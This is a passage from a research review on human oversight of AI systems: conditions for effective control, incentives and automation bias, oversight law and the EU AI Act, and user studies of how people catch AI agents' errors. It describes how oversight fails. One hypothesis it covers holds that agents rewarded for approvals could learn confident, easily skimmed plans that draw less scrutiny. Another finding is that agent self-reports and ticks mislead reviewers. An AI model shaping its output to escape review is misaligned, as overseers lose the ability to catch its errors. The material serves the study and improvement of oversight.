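Leveson's conditions for control cover power and knowledge, and her "goal" condition is close to the requirement of fitting intentions. The main addition to her conditions is self-control, which matters because human operators, unlike thermostats, get tired.

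Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring system that can illustrate the conditions. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%, and a hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A warning tool shows the manager the audio quality and the transcript's error rate.

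Suppose a well-qualified applicant with a bad microphone scores 35%. A manager who meets all four conditions notices the warning, watches the video and invites the applicant. The table uses invented details to show what happens when one condition at a time is missing.

| Missing condition | What is different | What the manager does | Would a better explanation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The software has already rejected everyone below 50% | Sees the error but can't reverse it | No |
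| Epistemic access | There is no warning tool | Takes the score at face value | Yes |
| Self-control | This is the 280th application of the day | Looks at the warning without taking it in | Only if it makes the warning easier to notice |
| Fitting intentions | The company pays a bonus for filling posts quickly | Understands the warning and moves on | No |

Partial failures also compound. Suppose the manager has time to review half of the applications properly, recognises 80% of the wrong scores in that half, and is willing to overrule 60% of the errors they recognise. If these rates are independent, the manager would catch 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24%, of all errors. A perfect explanation would raise this only to 30%, whereas enough time for every application would raise it to 48%.

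Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different amounts. Their definition therefore can't settle whether 30 seconds is long enough to judge a proposal. It is also hard to refute, because anyone who fails to catch an error must have lacked one of the conditions. To test it, researchers would have to measure the conditions first and then see who catches errors.

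### What the operator's answer can change

An operator can have some causal power, but very little. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or objections that the workplace ignores by default. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory to classify systems by how much a person's answers can affect the result.

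| Arrangement | What the person can do | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the system proceed or halt it | Accept or reject one route |
| Endpoint action | Make one choice that determines the result | Pick one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer repeatedly, with each answer shaping the next step | Settle the destination, the stops and the priorities in turn |

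A coding agent's yes-or-no prompt is close to trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues expect that arrangement to be especially vulnerable to fatigue, a lack of courage and automation bias, which is the tendency to defer to a machine instead of looking for information oneself. Involved interaction gives the person more influence and more information, because each question reveals something about what the system is doing. It can also make a large choice manageable, since twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish between more than a million options. However, the more often the person and the system take turns, the harder it is to say who is responsible for the result. This argument is based on the structure of the arrangements, and experiments would be needed to measure how large the effects are.

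An operator's power also depends on when they can use it. Manheim and Homewood use "control" only for operational measures that act before or while a system runs. They point out that oversight, which they define as governance and later review, can prevent a failure only through some control. An auditor who finds a mistake in last month's hiring can compensate the applicant or have the rules changed, but can't stop today's rejections unless somebody has built a way to stop them.

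By their account, control needs either limits set in advance or a person who can judge each action as it happens. A fuel injection pump works too fast for a person to judge, so engineers set its limits beforehand, which is practical because they can describe the whole process. Nobody can list in advance every situation a general-purpose agent might face, and its actions may also come too quickly for anyone to judge.

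### When refusing costs the operator more than approving

An operator with enough power and time may still have good personal reasons to approve a bad proposal. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a workplace where operators have to file a report whenever they override the system. An operator who doubts they can justify the override may accept an output they would otherwise reject.

Suppose an accepted error costs an organisation 200 and a needless refusal costs it 20. If *p* is the chance that a proposal is wrong, the organisation wants the operator to refuse when

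200 × *p* > 20 × (1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above about 9%. The operator faces different costs. An accepted error costs them only 10, because others share the blame. A needless refusal costs them 20, because their manager complains about the delay, and every refusal costs another 5 for the report. They gain from refusing only when

10 × *p* > 20 × (1 − *p*) + 5,

or when *p* is above about 83%. If the display correctly shows a 50% chance of error, a self-interested operator will read it, understand it and approve. More accurate information doesn't change the threshold, but abolishing the report and sharing the cost of errors differently would.

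Incentives can also lead operators to reject too many of a system's proposals. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that judges in several parts of the United States often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. One possible reason is that judges face public criticism when a defendant they released commits a crime, but rarely when they detain someone needlessly. The evidence doesn't test this explanation. It also shows that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is a problem of intentions or bias. Judges have ample authority and legal training, so authority and training don't guarantee good interventions either.

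Conflicting roles have a similar effect. The hiring manager has to fill the post with the best candidate and also guard against unfair scores, but extra interviews for applicants with bad audio delay filling the post. Employers can help through job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adds this to Sterz and colleagues' conditions. It suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people who have conflicting interests or mean harm.

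### Evidence of informed people who did not intervene

The clearest evidence on workload is Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. Testers let more of these commands through as a session went on, although the prompts still showed them. Fatigue could explain this, but so could growing trust in an agent that had caused no trouble until then.

The evidence on time pressure is less direct. The patient summaries did not clearly help medical experts who were in a hurry. This may be because information is of little use without time, but the summaries may also have contained the wrong information. Sterz and colleagues draw on psychology to argue that time pressure and reporting duties weaken oversight, but they do not measure either effect.

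People also fail to catch a system's errors when they are free to disagree with it. Green describes research on London police who used live facial recognition. Officers did not have to follow the system, yet they judged its matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. Green also cites a review which found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was right if it passed its tests.

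These findings show that people with relevant information and the power to refuse often don't use them. They provide less evidence about why. Only the planted-command experiment increased the workload while keeping the kind of information constant, and none of the studies varied what operators stood to gain or lose by refusing. The failures are not universal. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

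### Different people need different information

A single operator can't do every part of the job, so Gaube and colleagues divide it. Their framework separates the task, in this case choosing applicants, from its oversight. The people responsible for oversight monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the effect.

Monitoring can fail at three points, and each calls for a different remedy.

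1. **Availability.** The information may be missing or late. In the hiring system, the transcript's error rate has to be on the manager's screen before the decision.
2. **Detection.** The manager may not notice it. A clearer layout or fewer competing alerts would help more than extra data.
3. **Interpretation.** The manager may take a garbled transcript as a sign of an inarticulate applicant. Training and feedback on past decisions can correct this.

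Intervention also requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action whose effort, cost and timing suit the situation.

Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight into at least three layers. In the hiring system, they work like this.

| Layer | Who | Information needed | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Audio quality and transcript errors for one applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
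| Systemic | Technician | Scores and fairness measures across groups over time | Warn the others or stop the scoring software |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Reports from the other two layers, legal standards | Stop the software and propose a remedy |

The layers need different information because some errors can't be seen in single cases. Suppose the software takes 5 points off every applicant with a certain accent, and scores normally vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The manager can't see a 5-point error in one score. The technician can detect it by comparing 400 applicants with the accent and 400 without it, because chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 2 points only 5% of the time. This may come too late to help the people already rejected, so the manager needs to hear about the pattern before the next round.

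Division of labour has its own risks. In their hiring case, Gaube and colleagues noticed that two people with formal oversight duties might each leave a problem to the other. In their air traffic case, a layer of supervisors can protect controllers' time by watching the load on each sector and splitting a busy one, so that each controller has fewer aircraft to follow.

The framework helps organisations find gaps. Its creators filled in its template for four kinds of work but did not measure whether anybody caught more errors as a result. Two of its contributors, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also worked with Sterz, so the framework's use of the four conditions does not independently support them.

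### Oversight rules that make a flawed system look safe

Having a person in the process can even do harm if it persuades others that a bad system is acceptable. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency can comply by adding a person who approves everything. Others rely on officials' discretion, although officials often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. Others require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

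According to Green, the promise of oversight gives politicians and the public a false sense of security, so agencies can adopt algorithms that they should have improved or rejected. Green adds that when the algorithm then causes harm, the frontline official who approved its output gets the blame, although agency leaders chose the tool and the working conditions. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an operator who absorbs the blame while the faulty system stays in use.

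In a 2016 case that illustrates the false security, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion and required a list of known concerns about the tool to accompany its scores. But the same list accompanies right and wrong scores, so judges can't use it to identify which scores to distrust. The court also upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without COMPAS. Green replies that a tool is pointless if it never changes a sentence and needs a better safeguard than the court provided if it does.

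Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not start without approval. The agency, rather than the operator, would therefore need the information, such as how many errors its staff catch under normal working conditions.

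The evidence supports Green's warning more strongly for some tasks than for others. Many of the studies concern predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check at the time of the decision. People may do better when they can compare a proposal with a file listing. Green also relies partly on the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which the explanations gave people little they could check. Sterz and colleagues object to dismissing human oversight before anyone has settled what it requires. But if operators can't meet the conditions for oversight in a given job, both views imply that the operator is not a safeguard.

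### How agents can wear down the people who oversee them

An operator who starts out attentive and skilled may not stay that way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires, in four steps.

1. The agent asks for approval again and again. The user wants the work done and gradually stops reading the requests closely.
2. The agent does more of the work, so the user gets less practice and loses track of the details.
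3. The user becomes worse at recognising a bad plan.
4. If the developer counts approvals as successes in training, later versions may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans, which attract even less scrutiny.

The second and third steps restate what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Gaube and colleagues also warn of this loss of skill and cite an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI. The fourth step, which resembles the way human ratings can reward persuasive answers, is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

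Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people learned to use search engines sensibly, so they may adapt to agents too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and expects the user to authorise them as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and some of the evidence for lasting harm comes from early studies and self-reports. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these tools are necessary but that tired people rarely read them in depth. Others expect better-aligned systems to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody has shown this, and that training on people's preferences depends on judgements that the same fatigue can distort.

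Their remedies for organisations include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI and rewards for careful review. They also recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should grant it. A hospital or a bank could afford a separate reviewer, but a programmer working alone with a coding agent has to fill both roles and can only rely on breaks, practice and fewer requests to review.

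### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act legally requires some of these conditions for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. A programmer's coding agent does not usually count as high-risk. The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it.

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and human oversight measures. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Sterz and colleagues relate Article 14's list of required abilities to their own conditions.

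| What Article 14 says operators must be able to do | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
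| Intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Causal power, self-control |

Article 26 also requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do rather than what they want. Its heavy penalties give companies a reason to comply, but a company can meet the formal requirements and still reward its staff for approving quickly.

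These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Neither article says what an explanation of a particular output must contain. Operators have to be able to interpret the output, but the text doesn't state whether they must see the system's reasons, the alternatives or the uncertainty in each case. Article 13 asks for information relevant to explaining the output only "where applicable", and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example. A provider might therefore try to comply with highlighted words like those that led people to accept more wrong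 answers about beer reviews. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14's list omits the system's inputs, which can matter as much as its output. (Article 13 covers them in part, since the instructions must specify the input data where appropriate.)

The Act sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum workload, and Article 14's list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Technical standards should add some of the detail, but Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. If a company trained its hiring manager, installed a working stop button and allowed 20 seconds per applicant, it would be unclear from the text alone whether the company had broken the law.

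## Which information helps people catch an AI agent's errors

The EU AI Act does not specify what an operator should see about each piece of an agent's work, and until recently there was little evidence on this. Since 2025, several teams have asked people to check the work of language-model agents, or to correct it as it happens, and have varied what these people could see: the agent's process, its sources or the requirements of the task.

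*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems. Of these, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before somebody intervened.

### What a trace contains

A trace is the record of an agent's plan, reasoning text and actions that the person overseeing the agent can read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists its usual contents: an overview of the planned steps, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, references, and screenshots if the agent uses a browser.

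*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) divides each step of a web agent's trace into four parts. If an agent is looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, one step might record the page of listings it observed, its reasoning that the list needs sorting by price, its click on the sorting menu, and the page's address.

Most steps in an agent's trace don't help a person check its answer. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 traces by hand and found an average of 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed to verify how the agent had reached its answer. The rest included scrolling, loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

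### Errors that people missed with a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. Each person ran three tasks at once.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | Example of an error |
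|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent guessed a youth ticket price that it could not find |

The agent guessed the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two people noticed this. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. A list of actions is a poor way to reveal such an assumption because it doesn't show what the agent left out, which in this case was ticking a box that the site required for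 residents.

In the pizza order, the user had added side dishes and believed the log entry that all three items were in the cart, although the browser window showed that some were missing.

These figures measure what the person and the agent produced together, not how often people caught errors. Somebody who noticed an error but couldn't fix it still ended with a wrong result. The study also didn't compare the full trace with any other display, so it shows that a full trace doesn't prevent such errors but not whether anything else would.

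### Process, citations or requirements

The team then designed three summaries of a trace. For the aquarium task, they would look roughly like this:

- A **flowchart** shows the process, from opening the aquarium's site to finding the prices and calculating the saving.
- A **citation** summary explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the matching screenshots.
- A **specification** lists the requirements that a right answer has to meet, such as four visits by two adults and two children, and the assumptions the agent made, such as where the family lives.

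Twelve employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could also say that they had too little information to judge, and the researchers counted this as the right response for some tasks. The full trace was always available.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
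| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because its steps, such as "open the site, find the prices, calculate," look much the same whether the agent found the right prices or guessed one. The specification lists the facts the answer depends on. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two summaries suggested unjustified confidence.

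However, the comparison is seriously flawed because each summary came with its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The percentages for wrong answers match 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so a single task with an obvious error could account for most of the difference. People may also have caught more errors with the specification because they read more. They spent about a third longer with it and opened the full trace eight times, against four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some found the specification confusing without the context of the process.

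The specification also depended on the agent. The researchers wrote it by hand, but if the trace described a requirement as met, they ticked it even when the agent had not met it.

### A combined display that made people more confident

For a fairer test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included the specification in the trace and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking on a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new employees each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays.

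They report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the usual spread:

g ≈ (average with the new display − average with the ordinary trace) ÷ standard deviation.

People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the 41-second difference by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

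| | Ordinary trace | Combined display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

According to counts worked out from the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the combined display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers. People rejected two of these with the ordinary trace and none with the combined display. The error-catching rate therefore stayed at 54% while the false-rejection rate fell from 8% to zero. Gegoff and colleagues found a similar pattern with a transparent adviser for unmanned vehicles.

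People's confidence was a worse guide to whether they had caught an error with the combined display than with the ordinary trace. With the ordinary trace, people were about equally confident after catching an error (3.5) and after missing one (3.6). With the combined display, they were more confident after missing one (4.8) than after catching one (4.2). The green ticks may partly explain this, since they repeated the agent's own claims but looked like the results of a check.

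Twelve people are too few to settle these questions. With 24 wrong answers per display, chance could produce a gap of up to about 28 percentage points in the share of errors caught, so the display may have considerably helped or harmed people's ability to catch errors. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. Both intervals were also calculated as if every judgment came from a different person, although each participant made several, so the uncertainty is probably greater than they indicate.

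Another team found a similar result, which makes the pattern more credible. Zhang and colleagues built a display that opens live versions of the web pages an answer depends on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and change it on the page. Fourteen people compared this display with an ordinary one that showed the answer and its source links. Both included the trace. For each task, participants had to submit the correct answer themselves.

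When the agent was wrong, participants succeeded in 19 of 28 cases with the live pages and 17 of 28 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with the live pages, their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, and the average time for a correct answer fell from 168 to 130 seconds. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

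### A test that exposes the fault

Both displays helped people find things in the trace faster. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined instead how people check an agent's work. The researchers gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code on purpose. In two tasks, the fault was silent, meaning that the code passed the automatic checks required of every solution. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

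The programmers resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there are results, or 39%.

One task was to write a billing program that adds up a gym member's charges and subtracts refunds. The agent's version left out refunds. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Test | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
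| A charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Only the last test provides diagnostic evidence, meaning a result that depends on whether the fault is present. A program passes the other two tests with or without this fault, so passing them is not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). The same is true of generic checks such as rerunning the supplied example. Asking the agent to "check the code" without saying what to look for is not much better, because the agent may overlook refunds again.

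Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each of the 71 silent faults.

| Step | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

(People resolved two more faults by other routes.)

Few people skipped checking altogether. The most common failure was checking something that couldn't reveal the fault. Once people had evidence that could reveal it, they recognised the fault in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests that most people could have caught the billing error if somebody had shown them the refund test and its result. The figures can't prove this, because better programmers may have been both more likely to think of the test and better at reading it. Programmers who rated themselves as advanced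 resolved 57% of the silent faults, intermediates 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants left 43 faults unresolved even though they could open the complete list of requirements at any time. In the hardest task, the program had to combine overlapping classes in a timetable but keep back-to-back classes separate. The agent's version merged a class that ended at ten with one that started at ten, and only one person in 12 resolved this fault. To catch it, the programmer had to turn the requirement into a test in which one class starts exactly when another ends.

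### Confidence after a missed fault

In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to resolve a silent fault, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people had resolved the fault than when they had not (4.3 versus 4.1 in the first half of the session, 4.2 versus 3.9 in the second). An organisation that asks its operators how confident they are would learn very little about which work to recheck.

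Two other signs were more useful. On tasks where people resolved the fault, they rated themselves as more thorough (4.1 out of 5, against 3.5 on the others) and spent more time (10.8 minutes, against 5.8). But some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so slower reviewers don't necessarily catch more faults.

People may also check more carefully just after the agent has visibly failed. Each half of the session included one task in which the agent's code failed the automatic checks. People resolved 12 of the 24 silent faults that came directly after that failure, but 1 of the 11 that came after one correct piece of work in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people alert and that a single success relaxed them again.

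The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 11 cases came from six people, and the two groups faced a different mix of tasks, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. If people had only relaxed, they should also have returned to their usual rate of about 39%, which is how often they resolved the silent fault when it came before the visible failure, but they resolved only 1 in 11.

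After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent faults they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks concerned a relevant risk. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since nobody did all the tasks without feedback.

### Editing an agent's plan

In a larger test of displaying an agent's plan, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (*Plan-Then-Execute*, 2025) asked 248 online workers to complete six everyday tasks with an agent that first wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could only watch. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed.

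People's trust in a plan did not indicate its quality. Among those who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted a correct plan and the same share trusted a flawed one. Two of the flawed plans often worked anyway, so some of this trust was excusable. But at least 80% also trusted the third, which never worked.

| Task | Plan | Success with no involvement | Success when people edited the plan and approved actions |
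|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 13% |
| Set and change an alarm | Correct | 95% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 22% |

The currency plan combined both exchanges in one step. The agent turned every step into a single action, so it left one exchange out. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial and could have split the step with one click, but few did. They could see the whole plan, but could spot its flaw only by comparing it with how the agent works.

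In the alarm task, the agent's plan was fine and people made it worse. In the trip task, the plan was also fine, but the agent then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error nobody could have caught from the plan. People who saw and approved each action did better on this task than those who didn't, which was the only clear benefit of approving actions in the experiment. Across all six tasks, people's involvement made no reliable difference to success and increased their mental effort.

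The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025. A newer agent would make fewer of these mistakes, but its plans would probably look at least as convincing.

### Sources compared with explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging single answers from an AI: the source document, a set of top-ranked extracts, and an explanation written by a language model. People accepted more answers with the explanation than with the document alone, and were worse at detecting errors. They accepted fewer answers with the extracts. They judged lists and summaries most accurately with the whole document, though the differences may be due to chance.

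In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, when the AI was right, people who saw only search results and evidence were correct 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without the AI's help. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64% and 61.5%, so the evidence didn't clearly help people catch more errors than they would have caught alone. No other form of help improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

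Showing people more than one answer also helped mainly when the AI was right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's two most likely answers gained 17 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and a statistically uncertain 5 points when it was wrong. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

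Professional experience offers only limited protection against an AI's errors. In the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. When shown both the reasoning and the highlights, tutors followed wrong suggestions less often than members of the public (72% against 84%). With the reasoning alone, the rates were 75% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

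### Which views the results favour

The results count most strongly against the idea that operators can catch errors by reading an account of how the system worked. The flowchart did worst, people trusted flawed plans as much as correct ones, and written reasoning increased overreliance in two experiments. But specific details of the process were useful, such as the wrong location in the apartment search and the itinerary that didn't match the request.

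Research best supports giving people the means to check a proposal, mainly because of how programmers performed once they had diagnostic evidence. Source material also did well compared with explanations. But live web pages, which were close to an ideal checkable source, did not clearly raise the rate at which people caught errors. Easy access to evidence is apparently not enough if people don't know what to look for.

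Displaying requirements is promising but unproven as a way to help people catch an agent's errors. People found errors at the highest rate with requirements when the tasks differed between displays, but requirements had no advantage when the researchers balanced the tasks. The ticks beside the requirements came from the agent's account, so the experiments didn't test the independent displays of ecological interface design. People need evidence from outside that account, a demand supported by both the log that listed a missing pizza item and the ticks for unmet requirements.

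None of these studies varied the operator's authority. Participants were free to reject anything, but they still missed many errors. This fits the view that information is not sufficient by itself, as do the differences between beginners and advanced programmers.

The disagreement is partly about different errors, as a few examples show.

| Error | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The agent searched in the wrong town | The page it searched, with its settings |
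| It guessed a ticket price | A list of its assumptions |
| It ignored refunds | The result of a test with a refund |
| It combined two exchanges in one step | The action that each step will produce |
| It chose an unsuitable itinerary | The chosen itinerary next to the request |

A display that does well in one experiment may only have matched the errors that the researchers happened to include.

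### An experiment that could decide between them

To compare the views, researchers would have to give people the same finished work with different information about it. Its process, sources and requirements can each be shown or left out, which makes eight displays. Researchers should pair every display with every task and plant several kinds of error, including competent work towards the wrong goal.

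*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) already uses part of this design. Participants see reasoning traces with planted errors, presented in several formats in random order, and point to the step where the error occurs. Asking them to locate the error matters because people can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, which would count as a success if they only had to answer yes or no.

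Two additions to the study would test the remaining views, because each view predicts a different result. Some people should see requirements that a separate program has checked, while others see requirements that the agent itself has marked as met. Some should also get the result of a diagnostic test, such as the charge with an equal refund.

| If operators mainly need | The experiment should find that |
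|---|---|
| Goals and plans | Showing the process exposes wrong goals, even for people who have the sources |
| The limits of the task | Requirements expose errors that neither process nor sources do |
| The means to check | The test result raises the error-catching rate more than any description |
| Evidence beyond the system's account | Independent ticks help more than the agent's ticks, above all when its account is false |
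| Authority, time and skill | The displays differ little when people have half the time or pay a price for refusing |

Errors should appear in few tasks, perhaps one in ten, because people who expect an error in every other task check more carefully than they would at work. Researchers should report missed errors and needless rejections separately, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) does for AI-written plans and drafts. They should also measure how much reviewing each display requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a case in which two systems had almost the same accuracy, but people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

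Such a study would have to be far larger than the ones with 12 or 14 people. Suppose people catch 54% of errors without a certain kind of information and 69% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need about 160 judgments of wrong work with the information and 160 without it. If one piece of work in ten is wrong, they need 3,200 judgments in total, or 80 people judging 40 pieces each. They would actually need more, because judgments by the same person tend to be alike, and more still to test whether two kinds of information work better together.

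Participants should be people who do this work for a living. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers are only beginning to learn how people oversee AI in real workplaces. An employer could study this directly by planting harmless errors in the ordinary work its staff review, as long as someone removes any they miss.

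## How much to show operators, when and in what form

Designers of approval screens have to decide, without a decisive experiment to guide them, how much the screen shows by default, when it appears, and which of an agent's many actions are worth a person's time.

### Detail on the screen or a click away

One reason to show operators everything is that they can't ask for a fact they don't know exists. If an adviser has overlooked a thunderstorm, they have no reason to open a panel listing the hazards it counted. But detail uses up attention, which favors a short display. In the nuclear control-room experiments, operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant when separate screens showed an agent's steps and history.

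*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) proposes using both kinds of display on different occasions. Its agent, Mallard, is part of Project Bluebird, like Hawk and Falcon. Before Mallard issues a clearance, it simulates up to an hour of traffic, including changes in wind, slow pilots and a loss of radio contact. For training and validation, controllers get a detailed view with every planned route, the conditions that trigger each instruction, and a replay of how Mallard resolved each conflict.

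In live operation, the screen shows only what Mallard plans to do: the routes, the points where it will issue instructions, the clearances ready for review, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. Controllers see the reasoning only if they ask for it. Kent and colleagues had built prototypes of both displays when they published the design in January 2026, but had not tested the effect on controllers.

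A controller can see from the planned routes whether aircraft will stay apart, but not whether Mallard based those routes on an outdated wind forecast. They would ask about the forecast only if they already suspected it. Mallard alerts controllers without being asked when it finds no safe plan. A designer could treat other weak points the same way, for example by showing "wind data 40 minutes old" on the main screen.

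Operators tend to prefer the short display. Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, surveyed a small group of air traffic controllers and drone experts about a planned system for managing drones near airports. In normal operation, both groups found information about the proposed route and its results more useful than information about how the algorithm works. More than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see how it works. After the automation failed, however, both groups wanted nearly all the information, although they would then have the least time to read it.

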